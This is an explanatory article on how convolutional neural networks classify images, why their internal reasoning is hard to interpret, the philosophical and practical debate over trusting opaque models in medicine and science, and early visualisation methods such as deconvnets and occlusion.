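# Interpreting convolutional neural networks: why practitioners accept models whose internal reasons they cannot explain

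## How a convolutional network labels an image, and what explaining it would mean

A convolutional neural network (CNN) classifies an image by sliding small grids of numbers over the pixels, layer after layer, to produce a score for each category. A training procedure sets these numbers from labelled examples, and a network may have tens of millions of them. CNNs read handwritten digits in the 1990s, and since 2012 engineers have also used them to name objects in photographs, outline organs on medical scans and inspect goods in factories. Anyone with labelled test images can measure how often a network is right, but even its builders often cannot say which properties of an image led to a given decision. They disagree about whether that should stop people from using it.

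### From pixels to a label

To a computer, a greyscale photograph is a grid of brightness values, and a colour photograph is three grids, one each for red, green and blue. A filter is a much smaller grid, say 3×3, and its entries are weights. The network places the filter over one patch of the image, multiplies each pixel by the weight lying on it and adds up the products. Then it moves the filter along and does the same for the next patch. This operation is convolution, and the grid of sums that one filter leaves behind is its feature map. (Real networks also add a constant, the bias, to each sum.)

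A filter whose three rows are all (−1, 0, 1) subtracts the sum of a patch's left column from the sum of its right column.

| Patch (all three rows alike) | Sum for each row | Filter's response | After ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 5), dark to bright | −1 + 0 + 5 = 4 | 12 | 12 |
| (3, 3, 3), uniform | −3 + 0 + 3 = 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (5, 1, 1), bright to dark | −5 + 0 + 1 = −4 | −12 | 0 |

The last column shows the step that follows convolution in most networks. ReLU (rectified linear unit) replaces negative values with zero and leaves the rest unchanged. A response of 12 then means that the patch gets brighter from left to right. The mirrored edge now produces zero, so detecting it requires another filter with the signs reversed. This stage is easy to explain. Yuille and Kersten (2026), in *Computer Vision and Its Relationship to Cognitive Science*, describe edge detection as a derivative filter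 followed by a threshold, which is roughly what the table shows.

Many networks then apply max pooling, which replaces each small neighbourhood of a feature map with the largest value in it. Suppose the same filter passes over a strip whose rows read (1, 1, 1, 5, 5, 5). It fits in four places and gives 0, 12, 12, 0. If the edge moves one pixel to the left, the responses become 12, 12, 0, 0. Pooling over all four places gives 12 both times. The pooled value shows that there was an edge but loses some of the information about where it was. This helps the network recognise the same cat when it appears slightly further to the left, but makes it harder to trace a decision back to particular pixels.

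The filters of the next layer slide over the stack of feature maps instead of the pixels, and so on upwards. Near the top, most classic designs have a few fully connected layers, in which every unit receives every value from the layer below. The last of them produces the class scores, one number per class, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}$$

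Here $s_i$ is the score for class $i$. Softmax converts scores of 4 for cat, 2 for dog and 1 for fox into probabilities of roughly 84%, 11% and 4%. Adding ten to all three scores leaves the probabilities unchanged, because they depend only on the differences between scores. If these are the network's only classes, their probabilities will add up to 100% even for a photograph of a teapot.

Training starts from random weights. For each labelled image the procedure computes a loss, usually the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the correct class. If the picture above was a cat, the loss is about 0.17; if it was a fox, about 3.2. An algorithm called backpropagation then works out, for every weight in every layer, how the loss $L$ would change if that weight changed a little, and gradient descent moves each weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss:

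$$w \leftarrow w - \eta \, \frac{\partial L}{\partial w}$$

The learning rate $\eta$ sets the size of the step. Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton (2012), in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, used a slightly more elaborate version of this rule on batches of 128 images. Training went through 1.2 million images about 90 times and took five to six days on two graphics processors. The procedure adjusts the weights only to lower the loss, so nothing in it favours filters that a person could name.

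### Why the later layers are hard to read

The first layer of the network that Krizhevsky and colleagues trained has 96 filters, each 11 pixels by 11 pixels by 3 colours. Because these filters act directly on pixels, one can print them as small pictures and recognise what they show: stripes at various angles and spacings, and some coloured blobs. Training had produced something like the hand-made edge detector.

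A filter in the third layer measures 3×3×256. Its 2,304 weights multiply the values of 256 feature maps from the layer below, so they can't be printed as a picture. A large positive weight on map 117 means that the filter responds more strongly to whatever map 117 responds to. Finding out what that is requires looking at the second layer, where each filter has 1,200 weights over 48 maps from the first layer. The third layer has 384 filters, with nearly 900,000 weights in total.

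A convolutional network is hard to explain partly because of its size and partly because it uses ReLU and max pooling. A stack of convolutions alone, however deep, would be equivalent to a single large filter over the pixels, which one could print. With ReLU and max pooling, the effective filter changes from image to image, because each image determines which responses are set to zero and which positions supply the maximum. Engineers can't simply avoid this problem by building a shallower network without losing accuracy. When Krizhevsky and colleagues removed any one of the middle layers, the accuracy of the network's single best guess fell by about 2%.

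### The 2012 result and what followed

ImageNet is a collection of millions of labelled photographs, used from 2010 in a yearly contest. Under the rules described in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014), entrants train their programs on labelled images from 1,000 categories, then submit predictions for test images whose labels the organisers withhold. The usual measure is top-5 error, the share of test images for which the correct label is not among the program's five most probable guesses.

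In 2012 a CNN achieved a top-5 error of 16.4%, against 26.1% for the second-place entry, according to *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (Zeiler and Fergus, 2013). The winners' own paper reports 18.2% for a single network and 16.4% for the averaged predictions of five. Adding two more networks that had first trained on a larger part of ImageNet brought the winning entry down to 15.3%, against 26.2% for the runner-up. The gap was very large on any of these figures. The runner-up averaged several classifiers built on Fisher vectors, which summarise the local features of an image. It belonged to a tradition in which people designed the features and a program learned only the final classification.

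Some researchers had objected to neural networks because nobody designed the features. In a prologue to the 2017 reprint of their paper, Krizhevsky and colleagues recalled that the leading computer vision conference had rejected an earlier paper by Yann LeCun, a pioneer of CNNs, and his collaborators because a neural network gave no insight into how to design a vision system. The 2012 win did not resolve that objection, but most of the field switched to neural networks within a year or two.

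Transformers have increasingly replaced CNNs for most vision tasks, according to Yuille and Kersten, sometimes in hybrids that keep some convolution. A transformer cuts an image into patches and lets every patch exchange information with every other patch from the first layer on, whereas a convolutional filter covers only a small neighbourhood. Medicine is a partial exception. In radiotherapy, where software outlines organs and tumours before treatment, Buchner, Osuala and colleagues (2026), in *Next-Generation Segmentation in Radiotherapy*, report that most automatic systems still use a convolutional design called U-Net or one of its variants, and that transformers have not displaced CNNs in clinical practice. *A Leakage-Aware Comparative Benchmark of Machine Learning, Deep Learning, and Transformer Models* (2026), a study of leukaemia detection, cites comparisons in which fine-tuned CNNs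 beat compact transformers on small and moderately sized medical datasets. Le, Le and Vo (2026), in *A Hardware-Aware Comprehensive Study of Edge Vision Deployment*, find that lightweight CNNs also dominate on microcontrollers, chips that run on milliwatts and have less than a megabyte or so of working memory. Transformers are more accurate for the same number of weights, but the computation they need grows with the square of the number of patches. Some can still run on phones; one slimmed-down transformer takes about 1.6 milliseconds on an iPhone 12, about as fast as a standard mobile CNN.

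This success came with little explanation. A year after the contest, Zeiler and Fergus complained that there was "no clear understanding" of why the networks performed so well, and that without one, building better models came down to trial and error. Five years later, Hadji and Wildes (2018), in *What Do We Understand About Convolutional Networks?*, still found researchers using CNNs as "a black box that works". They distinguished the question of why some designs, such as those with a certain number of layers or a certain pooling rule, do better than others from the question of what a particular trained network has learned. An engineer may care mostly about design, but a radiologist deciding whether to believe an output needs to know about the particular network that produced it, and often about how it handled the particular scan.

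### Opaque with every weight in view

A CNN is opaque, or a black box, in the sense that people can check its outputs but cannot state the reasons for them, even though anyone who has the file can print every weight. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) argued that "interpretability" is several ideas under one name, and distinguished three senses in which a model can be transparent.

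The strictest standard is simulatability, which requires that a person can take the input and the weights and work through every calculation in a reasonable time. The 2012 network falls far short of this. Its first layer produces 290,400 values, each from 363 multiplications, or about 105 million multiplications in total. A person doing one a second without a break would need more than three years for that layer, and seven more layers would remain. Finishing the exercise might not help either, since the person would arrive at the same label as the network with no better reason for it.

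Decomposability is a weaker requirement. Each input, weight and calculation must have its own intuitive explanation, as when a branch of a decision tree reads "all patients with diastolic blood pressure over 150". The edge filter in the table meets this requirement, but an individual weight in a third-layer filter does not. This is the most troubling way in which a CNN is opaque, because even someone who can see every number still lacks these explanations.

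Algorithmic transparency concerns the training procedure. For a linear model, which multiplies each input by a weight and adds the results, mathematicians can prove that training will settle on a unique solution. Lipton saw no comparable guarantee that training a deep network would work on a new problem.

Lipton argued that simple models are not necessarily more interpretable than deep ones. A linear model with thousands of inputs is no easier to understand as a whole than a compact neural network. Its weights can also mislead. For example, the association between vaccination and flu risk may come out positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes age and immune deficiency. Deep networks start from raw inputs such as pixels, which people understand, while a linear model often needs heavily engineered inputs to perform as well. Lipton advised anyone who calls a model interpretable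 to say in which sense. A decade later, *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) still sorts models by the same three kinds of transparency and still describes interpretability as an ill-defined concept.

Lipton distinguished all of this from post-hoc explanation, in which a separate method extracts useful information from a trained model without necessarily showing how the model works. The method might generate a sentence, produce a picture or retrieve similar cases from the training data. People explain themselves in much the same way, without examining their own neurons. Post-hoc explanation leaves the model unchanged, so no accuracy is lost. But an explanation can be plausible without being faithful, meaning that it satisfies the listener but does not reflect what the model computed.

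### Where, what and how

Suppose a network labels a photograph "Pomeranian" and someone asks why. They may want to know which parts of the image led to the label. Researchers usually answer this with a saliency map, which marks the pixels or regions that most influenced the output. They may instead want to know what a unit inside the network detects. A unit is any element whose response can be measured, such as a single neuron or a whole feature map. To find out what it detects, researchers use feature visualisation, which means synthesising or selecting images that make the unit respond strongly. Or the person may want to know how the units' responses combined to produce this label and not another.

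People often confuse these questions, and an answer to one can mislead them about another. Zeiler and Fergus found an example when they covered parts of photographs with a grey square. In a picture of a car, the classification depended most on the wheel, but the most active feature map in the top convolutional layer responded to the lettering on the bodywork. A person who knew only what that map detects would naturally suppose that the network had identified the car by its lettering. In another photograph, the most active map responded to faces, while the output depended on a dog. Zeiler and Fergus attributed this to the classifier's use of several feature maps at once, so the question of how units combine has to be answered separately.

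Knowing which part of an image affected the score also doesn't show which feature the network used there. If covering the wheel lowers the score for "car", the network may have used the wheel's round outline, the texture of the tyre or the dark strip of shadow where it meets the road. A map of where the evidence lay cannot separate these features because they are all in the same place, yet they would not all be equally reliable in a photograph of a car in deep snow.

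Whether anyone needs such answers depends on what they want them for. People often say they need an explanation before they can trust a model. Lipton pointed out that if trust just means confidence that the model will perform well, then a sufficiently accurate model is already trustworthy and interpretability "would serve no purpose". On this view, people want explanations when the test score leaves out something that matters in use. Lipton's example was a model for predicting deaths from pneumonia, which rated patients with asthma as lower risk. This was correct in the data, because hospitals had treated those patients more aggressively. A hospital that used the predictions to decide who should get aggressive treatment would have withdrawn the care that had lowered the asthma patients' risk.

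Practitioners have drawn different conclusions from this. Some think good enough testing justifies using a network, whatever happens inside it. Others, including Zeiler and Fergus, want to examine the trained network to find out what it has learned. A third group, whose best-known advocate is the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, would rather build networks whose computation is itself the explanation.

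## The case for relying on tested performance

The materials scientist Elizabeth Holm informally surveyed colleagues in the physical sciences and engineering about deep learning, the family of many-layered neural networks that includes CNNs. A substantial majority said their main reason for avoiding it was that they did not know how to interpret the results. Holm took this objection seriously in a 2019 article in *Science*. An engineer who predicts that a bridge will collapse can explain why using physical models that other engineers can check, but a neural network offers no such explanation. Holm still thought it hasty to reject every black box, because an unexplained answer can be worth having if mistakes do little harm, if no other method gives better results, or if the answer leads people to new research.

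### Cheap errors, best results and new questions

Holm's main example of errors that do little harm comes from materials science. To study a material's internal structure, someone usually has to outline the objects of interest in an image by hand, a task called segmentation. This takes so long that researchers plan doctoral theses, and manufacturers plan quality control, to need as little of it as possible. A trained network segments images well but not perfectly, and a few disputed pixels matter very little compared with the time it saves.

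If a network is right 95% of the time, using it is better than doing nothing as long as the harm from a wrong answer is less than 19 times the benefit of a right one. Segmentation and targeted advertising, another of Holm's examples, easily meet this condition. Anyone can also check a segmentation by laying the outline over the image, without knowing how the network drew it.

Mistakes in reading mammograms are much more serious, since a missed cancer can kill. Holm still favoured using a black box if it gives the best results available, because rejecting the better method also leads to deaths. Holm cited evidence that trained systems help radiologists detect cancer, a claim that screening trials have since tested. Holm considered this use uncontroversial, partly because a doctor checks the answer. A self-driving car leaves no time for such a check. Holm expected these cars to become safer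 than human drivers eventually, and thought that objective measurements could show when. Whether society should then let them replace human drivers would remain a question of values.

The example of new research began with a deep learning system trained to detect diabetic retinopathy, a complication of diabetes that affects the eyes, in photographs of the retina. It performed at least as well as a committee of eye specialists. Such a system could also predict a patient's age, sex and cardiac risk factors from retinal photographs. Nobody had noticed that men's and women's retinas differ, so researchers began to investigate how and why they do. This requires very little trust in the network, because researchers can check its predictions of sex against medical records and use other methods to find the difference in the eye. Holm accepted that a black box cannot supply causes or understanding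 by itself.

### Unexplained judgements and unexplained medicines

Holm also pointed out that people routinely accept human conclusions without fully understanding where they came from. *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI* (Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard, 2023) cites a stronger version from Zerilli and colleagues, who observed that people are often wrong about their own motives and invent reasons afterwards. If a hospital relies on an experienced radiologist who cannot say exactly what looked wrong about a scan, it seems unfair to demand a fuller explanation from a network.

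The comparison exposes a double standard, but it gives no positive reason to trust a network, since two things can both be unexplained without being equally reliable. People also have long experience of how other people go wrong, while networks make mistakes that no person would. For example, a network may label an image of a panda a gibbon after someone alters a few pixels (Buijsman and Durán, *Epistemic implications of machine learning models in science*, 2024). However, the philosopher Alex John London noted that a computer system's accuracy is easier to measure and gradually improve than a clinician's. A hospital can test a network on ten thousand old scans with known outcomes, but it could hardly ask a radiologist to read that many.

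London's main argument is that medicine itself often lacks causal explanations. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and lithium has stabilised patients' moods for half a century although its mechanism remains uncertain. Explanations have sometimes done harm. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed removing as much breast tissue as possible would make cancer less likely to return. The theory was plausible and easy to explain to patients, but clinical trials eventually showed it was false. London concluded that careful testing matters more than explanation where causal knowledge is this patchy, and that a blanket preference for simpler, less accurate models, without evidence of some offsetting benefit to patients, is "simply a lethal prejudice".

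London also discussed the pneumonia model that rated asthma patients as low-risk. London would restrict each model to the specific task for which someone has validated it (here, predicting who dies under standard care), much as regulators approve a drug for particular conditions. This is sensible, but a test on past patients would have confirmed the low-risk rating. Someone could see the danger only by knowing either that the model linked asthma to lower risk or what happened when doctors acted on its predictions.

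London's own conditions partly address this. London says developers should test a system on several datasets that reflect the variety of real patients, then compare it with standard care in prospective trials that measure outcomes patients care about, and keep auditing it after deployment. The analogy with aspirin therefore supports relying on a network that has been through something like a drug trial much more than one that has only a high score on images set aside from its training data.

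Hatherley and colleagues accept that the use of drugs whose workings are unexplained is an argument against a total ban on black boxes, but they deny that the most accurate model is always best for patients. A correct output helps only if a clinician interprets it properly and acts on it. They cite interviews by Cai and colleagues in which some users wanted a system to be as accurate as possible, while others wanted it only to point out suspicious regions for a pathologist to examine. The second group might do better with a slightly less accurate system that shows why it flagged a region. This is only a possibility, and studies of clinicians at work would be needed to show how often it happens.

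### Can reliability justify belief?

Philosophers have tried to specify when a person may believe an output that nobody can explain. Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, begin with a problem for explanation methods. If a second program produces a heatmap meant to show how the first reached its diagnosis, a doctor needs a reason to believe the second program, which may be just as opaque. Explaining the second program with a third raises the same problem again. The argument works well against post-hoc explanation but has less force against an inherently interpretable model, which needs no second program.

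Their alternative is computational reliabilism, which Durán had earlier developed with Nico Formanek for computer simulations. It holds that if a person's belief results from a reliable computational process, the belief is justified, even if the person cannot follow the process. Durán and Jongsma imagine a system that calculates chemotherapy doses. Medical staff may believe that a given dose is right because the system produces trustworthy results most of the time. Four kinds of evidence can show that it does:

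- Developers verify and validate the system, comparing its output with known solutions and with experimental data.
- They analyse its robustness, to find out whether a result reflects something real or is an artefact of the model.
- They look at the record of successful and unsuccessful uses.
- Experts in the field assess it.

The argument then depends on the range of cases over which the system is reliable. Durán and Jongsma acknowledge that Watson for Oncology, a system that recommended cancer treatments, was not equally reliable at Memorial Sloan Kettering in New York and at Rigshospitalet in Copenhagen. Buijsman and Durán concede that the theory does not specify how the four kinds of evidence combine, or for which cases they establish reliability. One of their examples is a neural network that replaced part of a climate model and failed once the sea surface warmed by more than 4 kelvin,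 because its training data contained nothing that hot. By contrast, AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, works in almost all cases, largely because the library of known structures for single protein domains is essentially complete, so few new cases differ much from the training data. A hospital that buys a network needs to know whether its patients will differ much from the cases in the training data, and it cannot learn this from an average score on familiar data.

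Durán and Jongsma also separate believing a result from acting on it. Suppose a reliable system warns that a premature baby is at increased risk of sepsis, a life-threatening infection. One doctor gives antibiotics at once for safety, while another waits for symptoms for the same reason, because antibiotics have side effects and the baby may never develop the infection. Both can accept the prediction, but it does not settle what they should do. In *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021) found some of this reasoning compelling but still saw reasons for fear. They first discussed the gap between justified belief and justified action. Durán and Jongsma's *Response to our reviewers* lists the merits of computational reliabilism first among the worries that the critics shared.

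They also propose adding transparency to the list of reliability indicators, and at one point even call it necessary, though not sufficient. But they reject the idea that looking inside an algorithm could replace evidence of its reliability.

### Learning about the world from an opaque network

Scientists may want a model to help them understand a phenomenon, as well as to give outputs they are justified in believing. Sullivan (2022), in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models*, argues that a model can do this even if they do not understand the model itself. The usual obstacle is "link uncertainty", a lack of scientific evidence connecting the model to the phenomenon. Sullivan's case rests on three neural networks that are about equally opaque.

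| Network's task | Evidence linking it to the phenomenon | What Sullivan thinks people can learn |
|---|---|---|
| Identify melanoma from photographs of skin | Extensive: doctors already know that a mole's appearance is related to cancer | Why a particular mole deserves a biopsy |
| Predict 78 medical conditions from patient records | Partial: some patterns may reflect doctors' decisions and not disease | That such prediction is possible, and which correlations to investigate |
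| Predict sexual orientation from photographs of faces | Very weak: existing evidence largely contradicts the proposed theory | Nothing about the origins of sexual orientation |

Deep Patient, a neural network, learned from the records of more than 700,000 patients. One of its builders said, "We can build these models, but we don't know how they work." The network had unexpected trouble predicting diabetes without complications. Its builders suspected that this was because doctors screen for diabetes at routine check-ups, so having taken the test revealed little about a patient. If so, the network was relying partly on what doctors had chosen to test for.

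Given five photographs each of a gay man and a straight man, the face network told them apart 91% of the time, and for women 83%. Its creators took this as support for a theory that prenatal hormones influence both facial features and sexual orientation. But the photographs came from dating websites, and the network also picked up grooming habits and the conventions of profile pictures, which have nothing to do with prenatal hormones. The high score showed that the photographs contained information about orientation, but not where that information came from.

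Sullivan is right that background evidence makes a large difference, but the examples do not show that people can ignore what happens inside a network. Knowing that the appearance of moles is related to cancer supports the melanoma network only if the network uses the mole's appearance rather than something else in the photograph. Likewise, critics could object to the conclusions about faces because someone had found that grooming mattered. Sullivan allows for this, and counts saliency maps as a way to discover that a model is unsuitable. The argument therefore defends networks that people roughly understand more than networks they know only by their inputs and outputs. It also doesn't extend to all patients, because the melanoma network was trained mainly on white skin and is unreliable on other skin tones.

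The philosopher Eamon Duede argues that scientists can use an opaque network as a source of hypotheses without even a rough understanding of how it works. Philosophers of science distinguish the context of discovery, in which people come up with ideas, from the context of justification, in which they establish whether the ideas are true. Similarly, a chemist may get a hypothesis from a dream as long as the experiment that tests it is sound.

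One of Duede's cases comes from the mathematics of knots, closed loops in three-dimensional space. Mathematicians suspected a connection between a knot's geometric properties and an algebraic quantity called its signature. They trained a network to predict the signature from the geometry, and it was right about 78% of the time, well above chance, so a connection probably existed. They then measured how much each input affected the predictions, and three stood out. From these they formulated a conjecture, constructed knots that violated it, revised it and proved the revised version. The proof doesn't use the network, so it would be valid even if the network's predictions had been right by luck.

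The other case is predicting where aftershocks will occur. Given a place that had an aftershock and one that had none, the best available theory rated the first as the likelier site about 58% of the time, when chance alone would give 50%. A neural network did so 85% of the time. Researchers compared the network's predictions with known physical quantities and found that three quantities, which geophysicists had not considered relevant, accounted for nearly all of the variation in the predictions. They could then use these quantities to build a better theory and test it by the ordinary standards of geophysics.

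Duede accepts that opacity remains a problem when the output is itself the finding, as in a diagnosis. An independent check may still be possible, but often for only some of the answers. If a network flags a possible tumour, a biopsy can confirm or refute it. Nobody performs a biopsy on patients the network has cleared, so missed tumours, its most dangerous mistakes, are the hardest to notice.

### Why practitioners accept opaque models

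Most people who build and use these networks adopted them without waiting for a philosophical justification. The statistician Leo Breiman described their attitude well before the success of CNNs in 2012. Breiman (2001) divided statisticians into those who assume that a particular kind of process generated the data and estimate its details, and those who treat the process as unknown, use tools such as decision trees and neural networks, and judge a model by how accurately it predicts. Breiman, who had spent seven years as an academic probabilist before becoming a freelance consultant, estimated that only 2% of statisticians belonged to the second group, though many people in other fields did. He accused the majority of producing irrelevant theory and questionable scientific conclusions.

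This charge rests partly on what Breiman called the Rashomon effect, the existence of many different models that fit the same data equally well. If ten simple models offer different explanations but predict equally well, a good fit cannot show which explanation is true. An easily understood model may thus give its users a false sense that they understand the world. Breiman also believed that models must usually be complex to be accurate. Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, disputes that claim after 25 years of more powerful computers. The disagreement matters because if a simple model can match a complex one, the case for accepting opacity in return for accuracy disappears.

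By 2017 the predictive culture dominated machine learning, and some of its members were uneasy. Ali Rahimi, a researcher at Google, compared the field's practice to alchemy in an award talk at NIPS, a leading machine learning conference. The field's methods worked, but researchers often couldn't explain why. One example was batch normalisation, which rescales the values passing between layers. It makes networks much easier to train, but Rahimi complained that nobody understood it.

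In *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS*, LeCun called Rahimi's comparison of machine learning to alchemy insulting and wrong. Engineers built telescopes before there was a theory of optics, and steam engines before thermodynamics. Theorists tend to study simple phenomena until a complicated one becomes practically important, so a field that waits for theory may wait indefinitely. LeCun added that researchers had already neglected neural networks for more than ten years, despite good results, because they could not prove that training would converge. He compared this to looking for lost car keys under a street light after dropping them somewhere else.

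The two sides disagreed less than the word "alchemy" suggests. In *Response to Yann LeCun*, Rahimi agreed that alchemical methods are important and asked for simple experiments and simple theorems, so that newcomers could learn what experienced builders know by intuition. *An Addendum to Alchemy* (2017), a follow-up to the talk, asks for controlled experiments more than for mathematics, and calls "because it worked" a "justification of last resort". It also warns that just changing the order in which software adds up numbers can lead gradient descent to a drastically different solution.

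LeCun's history shows that useful inventions can come before theory, but not how much testing an invention needs before people depend on it. Gilbert, a critic quoted by VentureBeat, also objected that the kind of engineering LeCun described historically rested on natural science, whereas deep learning grew out of a metaphor about neurons. The argument was still going when Kolter (2024) offered a "lukewarm defense of alchemy" in *Is this really science?* But the dispute was about why training methods work in general, not about why a trained network gives a particular output.

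In *I don’t think people are ready to trust these algorithms at face value*, an interview study of machine learning in the diagnosis of rare diseases, interviewees said that they needed to trust both a tool's performance and the people who made it. Members of the public may be more willing than Holm's colleagues to accept opacity, at least in medicine. Hatherley and colleagues cite a citizens' jury whose participants were less likely to prioritize interpretability over accuracy in healthcare than in other fields. Explanations can increase clinicians' trust, decrease it or leave it unchanged, depending on how developers present them and how clinicians interpret them, according to the review *Application of Artificial Intelligence in Cancer*.

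### When the more accurate model stops being better

All of these arguments take for granted that the opaque model really is more accurate where people will use it. An invented example shows how easily that can change. Suppose that a network misses 5% of cancers at hospitals like those that supplied its training data, and 15% at unfamiliar hospitals. An interpretable model misses 8% everywhere. If a fraction $p$ of the patients with cancer come from unfamiliar hospitals, the network misses fewer cancers overall when

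$$5(1-p) + 15p < 8, \quad \text{that is, when } p < 0.3.$$

| Share of patients from unfamiliar hospitals | Cancers the network misses, per 1,000 | Cancers the interpretable model misses, per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50 | 80 |
| 10% | 60 | 80 |
| 30% | 80 | 80 |
| 50% | 100 | 80 |

A developer who tested both models only at familiar hospitals would see the first row and choose the network. That choice would miss more cancers on average if unfamiliar hospitals supplied more than 30% of cases, but would be the right one below that threshold. The threshold depends heavily on the assumed miss rates. If the network misses 25% of cancers at unfamiliar hospitals instead of 15%, the threshold falls to 15%. Interpretability does not by itself protect a model from unfamiliar data, so the interpretable model may get worse there too. If it misses 12%, the threshold rises to 50%. If the interpretable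 model missed only 5% everywhere, the network would have no advantage at any share of unfamiliar cases.

The averages don't show which patients bear the errors. With 20% of patients at unfamiliar hospitals, the network misses 70 cancers per 1,000 and the interpretable model misses 80. But among the 200 patients at unfamiliar hospitals, the network misses 30 and the interpretable model misses 16. Choosing the network would therefore mean fewer missed cancers overall but more among these patients. The calculation also leaves out false alarms and counts a missed slow-growing tumour the same as a missed fast-growing one.

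Holm similarly warned that the argument for using a black box when it gives the best results assumes an ideal black box and a user who can work out the consequences and say clearly which results are best. Real systems may be biased, may fail outside the conditions of their training, and may be brittle, or easy to fool. These faults can add to one another. A biased model does hidden harm through both its wrong predictions and its unfairness, and a brittle one can have blind spots that lead to extremely bad decisions. Someone comparing two average error rates may not know about any of these harms.

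In the example with 20% of patients at unfamiliar hospitals, the best policy would be to use the network at familiar hospitals and the interpretable model elsewhere. This policy would miss 56 cancers per 1,000, fewer than either model would alone. But it works only if someone can tell which hospitals are unfamiliar to the network. That can be hard, because a hospital that supplied training data last year may since have bought a different scanner.

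## The case for looking inside: which parts of an image mattered

A test score shows which of two networks is better, but not what to change in either. Zeiler and Fergus wanted to avoid the resulting trial and error. They hoped that pictures of what a network responds to would reveal particular faults that a builder could fix.

Between 2013 and 2016, researchers devised most of the methods still used to produce such pictures. All are post-hoc methods that show which parts of a single image affected a chosen response or class score. But they define "affected" differently, so two methods can mark different parts of the same photograph even when both work as intended.

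### Tracing a response back to the pixels

Zeiler and Fergus used a deconvolutional network, or deconvnet, which runs the operations of a trained CNN in reverse. The CNN first processes an image as usual. The researcher then picks one response in one feature map, sets every other response in that layer to zero, and sends the remaining value down towards the pixels. Each layer on the way takes three steps:

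1. Unpooling. Max pooling discards the smaller values, so nobody can reverse it exactly. The deconvnet therefore records where each largest value came from, in what Zeiler and Fergus call switches. It puts the value back in that place and fills the rest of the neighbourhood with zeros.
2. Rectifying. A ReLU sets negative values to zero, because the responses that the deconvnet is trying to reconstruct were never negative.
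3. Filtering. Transposed versions of the layer's own filters (in practice, the same filters flipped vertically and horizontally) spread each value over the patch that produced it.

For example, the edge filter with rows of (−1, 0, 1) gives 0, 12, 12, 0 on a strip whose rows are (1, 1, 1, 5, 5, 5). Pooling that keeps the larger value from each pair leaves 12 and 12, and the switches record that these came from the second and third places. To find out what caused the first 12, the researcher sets the other to zero. Unpooling gives 0, 12, 0, 0, and rectifying changes nothing. Filtering then multiplies the filter by 12 and places it over the pixels that produced this 12, so each row of the picture is (0, −12, 0, 12, 0, 0). If zero appears as mid-grey, the picture shows a dark pixel with a bright one to its right, where the image had a dark-to-bright edge.

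Because the switches come from a particular image, the result looks like a small piece of that image, with the structures that contributed most to the response standing out. It doesn't show everything that could excite the feature map. To get a broader view, Zeiler and Fergus took each map's nine strongest responses across the ImageNet validation images and projected each one separately.

The second layer responded to corners and to combinations of edges and colours, and the third to textures, such as mesh and printed text. Maps in the fourth layer were more class-specific and responded to dogs' faces and birds' legs, while the fifth layer responded to whole objects, such as keyboards and dogs, in many different poses. For one fifth-layer map, the nine original patches seemed to have little in common. The projections showed that the map was responding to the grass in the background, not the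 objects in front of it. Someone looking only at the patches would probably have missed this. As with the lettering on the car, this does not mean that any class score depended on the grass.

Zeiler and Fergus also projected responses at different stages of training. The lower layers settled within a few passes through the training images, but the upper layers took 40 to 50, so stopping early would leave them unfinished.

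The pictures were most useful when Zeiler and Fergus examined the design that won the ImageNet contest in 2012. Its first-layer filters covered very fine and very coarse patterns, with little in between. The second layer showed aliasing, the false patterns that come from sampling an image too sparsely, as when a striped shirt shimmers on television. Zeiler and Fergus attributed the aliasing to the stride, the number of pixels a filter moves between patches. They reduced the first-layer filters from 11×11 to 7×7 pixels and the stride from 4 to 2.

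| Network | Top-1 error, validation | Top-5 error, validation |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 design, as Zeiler and Fergus rebuilt it | 40.5% | 18.1% |
| Their redesign | 38.4% | 16.5% |
| Their redesign with wider middle layers | 37.5% | 16.0% |
| Six redesigned networks combined | 36.0% | 14.7% |

Top-1 error is the share of images for which the network's best guess is wrong. On the test images, the six networks together had a top-5 error of 14.8%, compared with 15.3% for the 2012 winning entry.

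The error rate clearly fell, but it is less clear how much the pictures contributed. The redesign also fully connected three of the middle layers, where the 2012 network had left out some connections to fit on two processors, and the error rates don't separate the effect of this change from those of the others. Widening the middle layers then reduced the error further, though no picture had suggested it, so the builders still relied partly on trial and error. The pictures gave them a specific idea worth trying, and the error rate showed whether it worked, which fits Duede's distinction between discovery and justification.

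### Covering parts of the image

Occlusion doesn't require access to the weights. A researcher places a grey square over part of the image, runs the network, records the probability of the correct class, moves the square and repeats. The recorded probabilities form a heatmap with one value for each position of the square. *Bridging Human and Model Attention* (2026) defines the importance of a region $U$ for class $c$ as the resulting drop in the class score:

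$$\Phi_c(U) = S_c(x) - S_c(x_{\text{without } U})$$

Here $x$ is the original image, and in the second term a filler such as plain grey has replaced the region.

Zeiler and Fergus tested whether a network recognises an object or merely its surroundings by covering parts of photographs with a square. In a photograph of a Pomeranian with a tennis ball, the probability of "Pomeranian" fell sharply when the square covered the dog's face. "Pomeranian" was still the most probable label for most positions of the square, but when the square hid the face and not the ball, the most probable label became "tennis ball". The ball had evidently supported that label in the uncovered photograph too, which nobody could have seen from the network's original answer.

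They concluded that the network does locate objects within a scene, but they printed maps for only three photographs, too few to show how often this happens. They also used occlusion to check the deconvnet. When the square covered the structure that a feature map's projection had picked out, that feature map's response dropped strongly, as it should if the projection was right.

In another experiment, they hid the same part of the face in five photographs of dogs. Hiding an eye or the nose changed the fifth-layer responses more consistently from dog to dog than hiding a random part did. The network seemed to match eyes across dogs to some degree, though it had not been explicitly trained to recognize them. By the seventh layer, most of the difference in consistency had disappeared.

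The grey square can add patterns to the image as well as hide them, because CNNs are very sensitive to edges and the square has four. In *A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2016), Grün, Rupprecht and colleagues found that the colour of the square affects how important the hidden region appears. Their software lets the user choose a colour or fill the square with random pixels, which make accidental shapes less likely.

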